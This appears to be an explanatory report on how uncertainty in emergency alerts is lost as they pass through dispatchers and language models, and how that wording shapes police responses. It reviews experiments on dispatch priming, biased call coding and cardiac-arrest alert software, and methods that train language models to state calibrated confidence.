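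### What models keep

Early experiments, on models now several generations old, suggested that language models retell stories much as people do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found human-like biases in chains of models, including biases toward gender stereotypes and information about threats and social relationships.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) directly measured what happens to hedges when Gemini 3.0 Flash passes texts along chains of 100 steps, with 100 chains for each text. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent.

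One text was an invented 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 pieces of information to track. On average, fewer than nine remained at the end, and most of the loss came within 20 steps. The name of the city was always kept. Hedges and claims disappeared fastest, with half of them gone after about one step, and percentages and quotations didn't last much longer. Asking the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader restored almost none of the lost information.

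This result alone doesn't prove that the messages became too certain. The article contained only two hedges, and a model that deletes a doubtful claim along with its hedge hasn't overstated anything. A better test used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The researchers scored each version's assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended close to 4.4. Tentative texts gained up to 1.8 points, and assertive ones lost up to 2.6.

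The models therefore made cautious texts firmer and overconfident texts milder. In alerts, "possible handgun, nobody has checked" and "confirmed handgun, two officers saw it" could end up sounding much alike. A responder could then learn little from the wording about the strength of the evidence, even if the alerts' average confidence was reasonable.

Alternative views also disappeared. When an article presented three perspectives on data privacy, on average fewer than one was still recognisable at the end. If models treat incident reports the same way, "they may live there" would be at risk of being dropped, as it was with the human dispatcher. Unlike the people in Moussaïd's chains, the models toned down highly emotional posts about changing jobs, although anxious posts usually remained recognisably anxious.

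These results all come from one model. The instruction to share the important parts encouraged it to shorten the text, and a different instruction might have led it to keep the hedges. The messages shrank to about 50 words, which suggests that the model mainly deleted text. Invented details in alerts are therefore more likely to come from the step where a model first describes an image or explains a detection than from later summaries.

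### Chains of people and models

An alert usually passes through far fewer than 100 steps, but even a few can make it sound more certain if hedges start to disappear at the first one. Both people and software pass it on. In the scanner apps, for example, a dispatcher repeats a caller's words, software transcribes and summarises them, and residents share the result.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested one link of such a mixed chain, from model to reader. Readers rated texts that had gone through the model chains as more credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. They didn't have to act on the texts or pass them on. No published experiment seems to have had people and models take turns relaying an uncertain report of danger.

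Together, the separate findings support two opposite predictions. A model could make an alarmist report less alarming before it reaches a dispatcher. It could also remove a witness's doubts, leaving a call-taker who already prepares for the worst with no reason to reconsider. The second outcome seems harder to correct, because people further along the chain can't restore a doubt they never heard about.

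Gillooly suggests that passing on a caller's doubts might have prevented the police shooting of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old boy, in Cleveland in 2014. The caller had said that the person with the gun was "probably a juvenile" and that the gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher didn't tell the officers. Gillooly proposes adding a box to the dispatch software that call-takers can tick when a caller is very unsure. The box is untested, and the officers would have learned from a tick that the caller was unsure, but not that they might find a child with a toy.

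## How does the wording of a report change what responders do?

Gillooly's tick box would help only if officers behave differently when they know a caller was unsure. Priming, the effect of advance information on how a person perceives and reacts to a scene, is hard to measure from real incidents because a dangerous situation produces both an alarming message and a forceful response. An experiment can keep the situation the same and change only the message.

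### A phone or a gun

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how dispatch information affects officers' decisions to shoot, using 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. He published the results as *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), and Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and had an average of 11 years' experience. Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a dispatcher report a "possible trespass in progress" by an unfamiliar man who was walking around a house and "peering in the windows". The dispatcher also described the man's clothes and said he was white.

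A control group of 100 officers heard nothing more. The others received one of two updates, chosen at random, while they were supposedly on their way:

- "subject appears to be holding a gun"
- "subject appears to be talking on a cell phone"

The screen then showed a man who matched the description, with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand. About half of the officers saw him point a phone at them, as if filming, and the rest saw him point a handgun. The table shows how many officers shot him.

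| Update | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |
| None | 28% | 100% |
| Holding a gun | 62% | 100% |

If the groups were about the same size, each figure in the middle column comes from roughly 50 officers. Chance alone is then very unlikely to explain the gap between 28% and 62%, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 percentage points.

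The officers didn't seem to know that the message had influenced them. In Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, Taylor recalls that they often said they decided based on how the man's hand moved, and that "none of them brought up the dispatch information". An investigator who relies on an officer's account of a shooting could therefore overlook a misleading message.

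Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. But the officers may also have been making reasonable use of what they had heard. On patrol, a gun is more likely to be present when someone has reported one. The officers had no way of knowing that this wasn't true in the simulator, where Taylor had paired the messages and videos at random.

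### The gun message already had a hedge

The message that preceded the 62% rate of mistaken shootings included the hedge "appears". *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), the University of Colorado Denver's own account, gives the wording as "appeared to be holding a gun", which differs only in tense. So an alert can more than double the rate of mistaken shootings even when the hedge reaches the officer, at least in a simulator.

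Hedges may still help. Taylor had no group that heard "subject is holding a gun", and more than 62% of officers in such a group might have fired. "Appears to be" is also a weak way to express doubt, because an officer could easily take it as ordinary police language for what a witness saw. A message such as "the caller saw something dark in his hand and isn't sure what it was" gives a reason for the doubt and leaves open the possibility that the object was a phone, but Taylor didn't test a message like that.

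The reassuring message, that the man appeared to be on the phone, had the same hedge. Officers who had heard it shot him much less often than those who had heard nothing about his hands. The hedge evidently didn't stop officers from relying on either message, and how often they shot depended heavily on which object the message named.

A hedge may also have more effect earlier in an incident. Officers who know a report is doubtful could park further away, stay behind cover or watch longer before approaching. Taylor's officers couldn't do any of this, because the simulator put them directly in front of the man and gave them only a moment to decide. For the same reason, Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time.

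In two real cases that Taylor cites, the dispatched reports were firmer, and officers killed unarmed men. One man, reported to be "brandishing a knife", had a pen. The other, an elderly man reported to be "brandishing a revolver", pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

### How a warning affects the decision

A warning could make officers more inclined to shoot before they see anyone, or it could change how they interpret what they see. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) tried to separate these effects with a drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two options.

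The model treats a decision as a marker that moves along a scale. If the marker reaches the top, the person shoots, and if it reaches the bottom, the person doesn't. Four numbers describe the process:

- The threshold, α, is the length of the scale. A more cautious person has a longer one and needs more evidence to decide.
- The starting point, β, is the marker's initial position as a share of that length. Above 0.5, the person leans towards shooting before seeing anything.
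- The drift rate, δ, is how fast the evidence moves the marker on average. It is positive if the object looks like a gun and negative if it looks harmless.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as pressing the button.

The marker also moves at random, so people sometimes make mistakes. If the random movement has a standard size of 1, the probability of shooting is

P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2δβα)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2δα)).

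In an invented example, a person sees a phone, and the formula gives a 12% chance of shooting when α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = −2. If a false warning makes the phone look less harmless, raising δ to −1, the chance rises to 27%. If the person also starts out more reluctant to shoot, with β = 0.43, it falls to 21%, still well above 12%.

Researchers showed students and police officers photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a soda can. The participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, they saw a message such as "The suspect is an armed Black male" for two seconds. The stated race was always correct. Half of the messages included the word "armed". The man had a gun 75% of the time when the word appeared and 25% of the time when it didn't.

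The table gives the error rates from the last of the three studies, in which 118 students and about 50 officers saw such messages.

| Participants and message | Shot an unarmed man | Failed to shoot an armed man |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, no mention of a weapon | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| Officers, "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Students, no mention of a weapon | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Students, "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% |

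The warning helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. According to the model, both effects came from a change in the drift rate, which is how quickly evidence builds toward a decision. After a false warning, a harmless object provided weaker evidence against shooting.

The researchers had expected a warning to make people readier to shoot, but it moved the starting point towards not shooting, by about 0.07 for officers. To check that the model was measuring this correctly, they ran a separate study that rewarded students with points for shooting, and the starting point moved towards shooting, as expected.

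Johnson and colleagues suspect that people overcorrected because they knew the warnings were unreliable. The instructions hedged by describing the weapon information as "generally (but not always)" correct. Several participants reported trying to ignore the warnings, but they evidently failed. The researchers suggest that a warning changes the question people ask from what the object is to whether it's a gun. If so, telling people that a source is unreliable can make them more cautious before they look at the scene, but still more likely to mistake a phone for a gun once they look. The researchers didn't vary how reliable the warnings were, so this remains a hypothesis.

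Eye-tracking could test how a report's wording affects responders. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links accurate decisions to looking at the right place. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. A warning that made officers look at the hand sooner could improve their accuracy, if they hadn't already decided what they would see there.

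### When a warning does more harm than good

The officers' error rates show how much a warning's value depends on its precision. Suppose officers are warned that each of 100 men is armed. If 75 of them are, as in the experiment, the warning prevents about 8 failures to shoot an armed man and causes about 2 shots at unarmed men. If only one is armed, it prevents about 0.1 failures and causes about 8 shots at unarmed men. Passing on every alert in Baltimore County unchecked would be closer to the second case, because very few alerts there required a call to police. If the two errors are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm only when it's right more than about 44% of the time.

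These numbers illustrate the principle and aren't forecasts. Officers who received mostly false warnings would probably learn to discount them. Participants could also have noticed that men were usually unarmed when the message didn't mention a weapon, so the comparison isn't with officers who knew nothing.

Pressing a button is also very different from firing a gun. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, an earlier paper by the same group, points out that its participants were never in danger and had to shoot whenever they saw a gun. Police officers have to judge the whole threat, and a gun is only one part of it. Taylor's simulator was more realistic, but it always showed a man making a sudden movement, which most people the police approach don't do. Real officers may also hold back longer. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police training, cites research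 in which Norwegian officers tended not to fire in real confrontations until someone attacked.

That paper also explains why officers want to know about real guns. In an experiment it cites, suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back, so an officer who waits to be sure may be too late. Every officer in Taylor's simulator shot the man with the gun, but Taylor noticed that those who had heard about a phone fired "much later". A falsely reassuring message could therefore get an officer killed, and the table of who fired doesn't show that risk.

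Taylor thinks it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold information about weapons, or officers to ignore it. Frayne and Clawson (2023) go further in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, a column in a journal for emergency dispatchers. They recommend a study, apparently the one by Johnson and colleagues, as scientific evidence for "the value of dispatch (prior) information regarding race and weapons". The results support that claim when the information is correct. But officers shot more unarmed men when the weapon information was wrong, so the results equally support checking a report before passing it on.

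### Thirty-one call-takers in Michigan

*Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) examined whether priming also happens on real calls, using 20,764 calls to a dispatch centre in south-east Michigan. The calls concerned mental-health crises and assaults in public, where call-takers have a lot of discretion. Gillooly told Andrea Grant that a call-taker may have seconds to decide whether a mental-health call is about a "suicidal subject", which has high priority, or needs a lower-priority "welfare check".

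Gillooly used differences between call-takers instead of simply comparing high-priority calls with other calls, because officers would find more danger at the high-priority calls even if the label had no effect. Some call-takers give a high priority to the same kind of call more often than others do, a tendency Gillooly calls alarmism. Which call-taker answers is close to random, so alarmist and calmer call-takers should receive equally serious calls on average. A summary by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy research organisation, reports that the 31 call-takers' alarmism was unrelated to the caller's problem, the year, the season, the neighbourhood or the responding police agency.

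The method, known as instrumental variables, then divides one difference by another:

effect = difference in how often officers code calls as high priority ÷ difference in how often call-takers do.

Suppose an alarmist call-taker rates 40% of calls high priority and a calmer colleague rates 20% high priority. Suppose also that officers, after going to the scene, code 28.4% of the first call-taker's incidents as high priority and 20% of the second's. Dividing the 8.4-point difference in officers' codes by the 20-point difference in call-takers' ratings gives the effect of a high-priority rating, which raises the chance that officers code an incident as high priority by 42 percentage points.

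Gillooly found that when a call-taker had coded a call as high priority, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to do the same. The figure applies only to borderline calls, where the priority depends on who picks up the phone, and not to calls that every call-taker would treat as urgent, such as a stabbing.

The label mattered more for mental-health calls. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that when an alarmist call-taker had classified the call, officers were six times as likely to code a mental-health call as high priority and twice as likely to code an assault that way. One possible reason is that an assault often leaves injuries and witnesses, so officers can judge its seriousness for themselves. The behaviour of someone in a mental-health crisis is more ambiguous, so officers may depend more on what the dispatcher said.

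The calculation assumes that a call-taker affects officers only through the priority code, but alarmist call-takers may also write more alarming notes. In that case, the 42 points measure the effect of the whole message. Officers also drive faster to high-priority calls and may arrive while a fight is still going on, so some incidents could really have looked more serious. An officer may also leave the dispatcher's code in place because changing it takes effort. Gillooly measured how officers classified incidents and didn't test whether they used more force.

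### Race and the code for a gun

In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues, advance information reduced racial bias. Students who received no messages shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed white men. This gap disappeared when messages always gave the man's race correctly. Officers showed no significant bias in their errors with or without messages. Without messages, they started out slightly closer to a decision to shoot when the man was Black, but this difference also disappeared when they knew his race in advance. The researchers suggest that the information may have helped by reducing ambiguity, since people rely more on stereotypes when they are unsure.

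Real messages can introduce their own bias, however. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), a preliminary draft, examines calls in Columbus, Ohio, that potentially involved a gun. Call-takers choose from about 130 codes. The code "person with a gun" requires at least two officers, one trained with a shotgun or rifle, plus a sergeant and a helicopter. The code for a suicide attempt requires two officers, one trained in crisis intervention. The choice of code therefore determines who arrives, what skills they have, and what they expect.

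Pandey removed any mention of race from each call-taker's written summary, then used a language model to turn the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then sorted the calls into 275 groups with similar summaries. Pandey compared calls about white and non-white people within the same group and police precinct.

| Type of call | Increase in "person with a gun" codes for non-white people | Relative to the rate for white people |
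|---|---|---|
| Domestic conflict | 9.6 percentage points | 33.8% |
| Mental-health or other behavioural crisis | 6.2 percentage points | 29.1% |
| Other calls | 1.5 percentage points | 3.7% |

For domestic conflicts, the code was used for about 28% of white people and 38% of non-white people in similar situations. The summaries may hide part of the difference or create some of it. If a call-taker describes a Black man's behaviour as more threatening, Pandey's method compares that call with more serious ones and misses the bias. If a call-taker leaves out a detail that justified the code, the method could report bias where there was none. Many calls also had no record of the person's race.

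The evidence on officers' actions is weaker. In domestic conflicts, officers were 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an arrest if the person wasn't white, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Pandey accounted for the dispatch decisions. This is consistent with the dispatcher's code influencing officers, but Pandey calls it only suggestive, and found no racial differences in officers' actions for the other types of call.

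### Tone of voice

Officers listening to a dispatcher over the radio hear the dispatcher's emotion as well as the words. *Found in Translation* classifies public recordings of dispatchers by vocal intensity, including pitch and speed, and looks for patterns in how officers responded. It concludes that a raised voice may increase officers' stress and a flat one may lead them to underestimate the danger. It also notes that three American organisations that set dispatcher standards ask for a calm, controlled voice but don't explain how to train dispatchers to use one.

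A dispatcher's tone could plausibly change how officers respond, but recordings can't establish that it does. Dispatchers sound tense when something terrible is happening, and officers would react to the event even if the voice were calm. Two of the cited recordings and reports concern police officers who were killed. An experiment would have to play the same words in different voices, as Taylor played different words before the same video. A synthetic voice could make this easy, but someone would also have to choose the tone for any alert system that used one.

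### Alerts that changed very little

Responders don't always follow an alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated, every second, the probability that someone's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see an alert. Dispatchers, most of whom were nurses, could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

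The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Dispatchers who saw more than four false alerts for every true one had good reason to trust their own judgement. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers couldn't tell a well-founded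 alert from a poor one.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. The dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these cases without help, which left little room for improvement, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 percentage points. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues suspect they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them.

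If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. A health service might accept that ratio because an unnecessary ambulance seldom hurts the patient, but it would be much harder to defend if the responders were armed.

Copenhagen's dispatchers were listening to the same conversation as the software and could ask the caller another question, while Taylor's officers had only the dispatcher's message until the man drew something from his pocket. An alert probably has more influence on people who have no other information and no time to get any, so it would influence an officer on the way to the scene more than a reviewer who can open the video. No one has tested this by giving the same alert to both.

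### What people add to a short alert

People also fill in what an alert leaves out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones and click on any that became critical, with help from a voice assistant. Before each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, participants read a briefing about some of the problems to come.

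In half of the experiment, one assistant named every problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. In the other half, a second assistant kept track of what the participant should already know. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant said only "battery low" and used the extra time to report another problem. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they detected more problems overall with this assistant.

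Das and colleagues describe a listener's interpretation as

L(meaning | words) ∝ S(words | meaning) × P(meaning),

where S is how likely a speaker would be to use those words for that meaning, and P is how likely the listener thought the meaning was beforehand. Suppose that dispatchers are equally likely to say "weapon" for a gun and for a knife. The word then doesn't help to distinguish between them, and the listener falls back on expectation. An officer who believes that nine in ten weapons at schools are guns will understand "weapon" as "gun" with 90% confidence.

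That was harmless with the drones, because the briefings matched what was about to happen. The report about Taki Allen also used the word "weapon", and an officer who filled in the rest from past school shootings would have imagined something much worse than the camera recorded. A vague word can therefore frighten a responder about as much as a false detail, even though it stays closer to the evidence.

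Das and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message if they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person. The police studies used only messages from people, so they don't show how officers would treat a model's text. Officers might be more cautious with it, or less cautious if they consider software objective. In many cases they wouldn't know that a model wrote it, because a dispatcher would read it to them over the radio.

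## Can a model put its uncertainty into words that readers understand?

The officers in Taylor's simulator heard that a man "appears to be holding a gun", which indicated some doubt but not how much. Researchers have found ways to train language models to hedge more precisely, but someone first has to decide what the words should match.

### Three possible targets

Suppose a vision-language model writes the alert for the car-park detection, using both the frame and the detector's output. In this invented case, its wording could match any of three numbers:

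- The detector gave "handgun" a score of 0.62, which suggests "probably a handgun".
- The model answers "handgun" nine times out of ten when a program repeats the question, which suggests "very likely a handgun".
- Staff who reviewed similar alerts found a gun in one case out of 100, which suggests "almost certainly not a handgun".

Researchers call it faithful calibration when a model's wording matches its own confidence, and factual calibration when the wording matches how often the model is right. To match a detector's score, the model mostly has to copy it accurately. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between being correct, reflecting what the model knows, and staying faithful to the information supplied. They found that most research tests only whether uncertainty predicts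 correctness.

A responder needs to know how often such alerts are right. The other two numbers help only if they predict this, and they may not. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) gave a model called QwQ-32B a set of very hard expert questions. It answered 11% correctly, while three measures of its internal confidence averaged between 61% and 82%. Even if its words had matched its internal confidence perfectly, it would have sounded far too sure.

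### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the usual measure of faithful calibration. It splits a text into separate claims and compares two numbers for each:

F = 1 − mean |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim after reading only the text. Another language model estimates it using some scored examples. Yona and colleagues compared these estimates with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely", and the two mostly agreed.

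To measure confidence, a program asks the model the same question 20 more times and counts the answers that contradict the claim. If the claim is "handgun" and eight of the 20 answers are "phone", the confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

An invented alert with three sentences might score as follows.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person in the east car park is holding a handgun." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
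| "The person is almost certainly heading for the entrance." | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "There is an even chance that someone else is behind the car." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The gaps average 0.33, so F is about 0.67. The well-hedged third sentence raises the average, so the alert gets a middling score even though its two most important claims are much too firm. F also penalizes too much doubt and too little equally, which may not suit an alert about a gun.

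A simple average of F across questions can be misleadingly high for a model that is nearly always confident. Yona and colleagues therefore give each confidence level equal weight in the average. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5. But a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its average gap would be only 0.25. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

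The judge can also introduce errors. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, but the models' own beliefs about a statement distorted the numbers far more than people's did. A judge model that assigns a low probability to guns in schools might rate "probably a handgun" as less decisive than a guard would.

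### How models hedge without special training

The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 didn't hedge unless told to, and without that instruction they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged when they were confident and answered firmly when they weren't.

Newer models hedge more readily, and each may use hedging words in its own consistent way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, readers could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

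On new questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On questions from other sets, the average error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points.

The hedges also had similar average confidences, so the choice of hedge conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently from one set to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A guard could probably learn something from whether such a model hedged, but not much from whether it wrote "possibly" or "probably".

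Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason at length before answering did not by itself bring its words closer to its confidence, and that instructions that had helped other models mostly failed with reasoning models. They measured confidence using the model's internal numbers, the probabilities of its words and repeated answers, and the three measures gave different results for the same text. The confidence that a model's words are supposed to match therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

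### Asking for a number instead

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage. In Ferdous's study of degraded food photos, Qwen2-VL-2B stated a confidence of about 87% to 90% under every condition. Ferdous compared these figures with the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, which a program can read directly from an open model.

Each measure was scored by how often it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equal to chance. For moderately dark photos, the word probabilities scored 0.92 and the stated percentage scored 0.61. The model made only about eight errors on these 100 photos, so the exact figures are uncertain. In severe darkness, where most answers were wrong, the word probabilities' score fell to 0.62, which Ferdous could not reliably distinguish from chance. A model's internal probabilities can therefore be more informative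 than its stated confidence, but this advantage disappeared in the darkest photos.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to predict how well it has reported its own confidence. Reinforcement learning has a model try several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their version works as follows:

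1. The model learns a format in which a confidence score follows each sentence.
2. It writes several answers to the same question. A program compares them to estimate the model's actual confidence in each sentence.
3. Each answer earns a reward for scores that match this confidence, with smaller parts of the reward for correctness, factual calibration and format.
4. The model predicts what share of its scores were close to its actual confidence.
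5. If an answer's scores matched better than the group's average, the program increases that part of its advantage over the group, and increases it more if the prediction in step 4 was accurate.

The program multiplies that part by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose three of an answer's four scores were close, so the actual share is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.95 gets Z = 0.96 and a multiplier of 1.96, while one that predicted 0.25 gets Z = 0.75 and a multiplier of 1.75. Good self-judgement therefore adds a moderate bonus but can't make up for poor scores.

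A second model then turns the scores into words. It rewrites the answer using a list of possible hedges for each score and a description of the audience. Because this step is separate, a company could change the style of its hedges without repeating the training.

The table shows results averaged over ten sets of questions. The measure is a variant of the one by Yona and colleagues, and a perfect score is 1.

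| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Instructions to reflect on its uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| New method, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| New method, confidence as words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With special instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Both small models did better after training, and Liu and colleagues report that the method worked about equally well at all levels of confidence, which a model that always used the same hedge could not achieve. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier method, which added hedges to training answers based on the average number people assign to each hedge. That method scored only 0.66 and 0.67 in the same comparison and did worst when the model's confidence was low.

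The choice of training questions had a large effect on accuracy. Liu and colleagues picked 2,000 from one set, half with the best match between the model's hedging and its confidence and half with the worst, as rated by the model itself. When they trained Qwen3 8B on randomly chosen questions instead, its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, compared with 57% after the full method. A company that trained an alert model to hedge would have to check that it still recognised objects as well as before.

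### Replacing the hedges afterwards

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and rewrite its output, aiming for factual calibration. One of their measures, which they call "faithfulness", compares the text with the truth rather than with the model's confidence.

Their program first estimates how sure an answer is, either from how sure it sounds or from the model's probabilities or repeated answers. It then corrects this estimate with a formula called Platt scaling:

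new confidence = σ(w × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b),

where p is the old estimate and σ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The program chooses w and b to fit a collection of answers that graders have already marked right or wrong. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.5, an answer that sounds 90% sure should sound only about 65% sure.

The program searches a list of hedges for the five closest to the corrected confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. Yeh and colleagues built the list by putting each hedge into sentences that nobody can check and having three language models rate how sure the sentences sounded. The list records each hedge's average rating and how much its ratings varied.

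They tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. When the first confidence estimate came from repeated answers, the average gap between how sure the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. Just telling a model to hedge worked less well. Giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list also worked less well, which suggests that models need help choosing a hedge even when they are given the right level of confidence.

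The same three models that rated the hedges also scored the final texts, in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's in a separate test, but they did not check whether readers relied more sensibly on the rewritten answers.

This method seems the easiest to adapt to alerts, because it accepts any confidence signal. An operator could feed it a detector's score and fit the correction to alerts that staff have already reviewed. But Yeh and colleagues didn't test it with a detector. They also warn that a correction learned in one setting works in another only if the errors go in the same direction in both. If a model is overconfident at night and too cautious by day, a correction learned from night footage could make the daytime alerts worse.

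### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

The third approach trains a model to report a probability by using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability that it really expects. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give a model that states a confidence of p a reward of

- 2p − p² if the answer is right
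- −p² if the answer is wrong.

If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, p, equals the answer's chance of being right, q. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating either 100% or 20% earns 0.20. The best possible average reward is q², so the model can also raise its reward by finding better answers, but not by deliberately giving wrong ones with low confidence.

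| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has a chance q of being right, the marker raises its expected score when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below about 57%. A designer could move this threshold by changing the points. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%, leaving 41% without one.

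Such rewards don't always teach a model to tell good answers from bad ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so the models had little chance to learn that stating low confidence sometimes earns a higher reward. After training with the same kind of reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

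To fix this, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples with a wide range of confidences. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then set a target confidence for each answer. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 20 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. They select equal numbers of examples for each target, and train the model to copy the reasoning only from right answers. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning improved calibration with all five methods they tried.

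Another option is to train only the words that express uncertainty. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) does this by rewarding a model when its stated uncertainty matches the variation in its repeated answers. Its measure of variation gives more weight to conflicts between similar sentences, such as "the answer is 52" and "the answer is 53", which many measures treat as near agreement. On a set of trivia questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.031, compared with 0.551 for a model that was only asked for its confidence. Alerts would need the same attention to small differences in wording, because "he is holding a phone" and "he is holding a gun" are also similar sentences with conflicting meanings.

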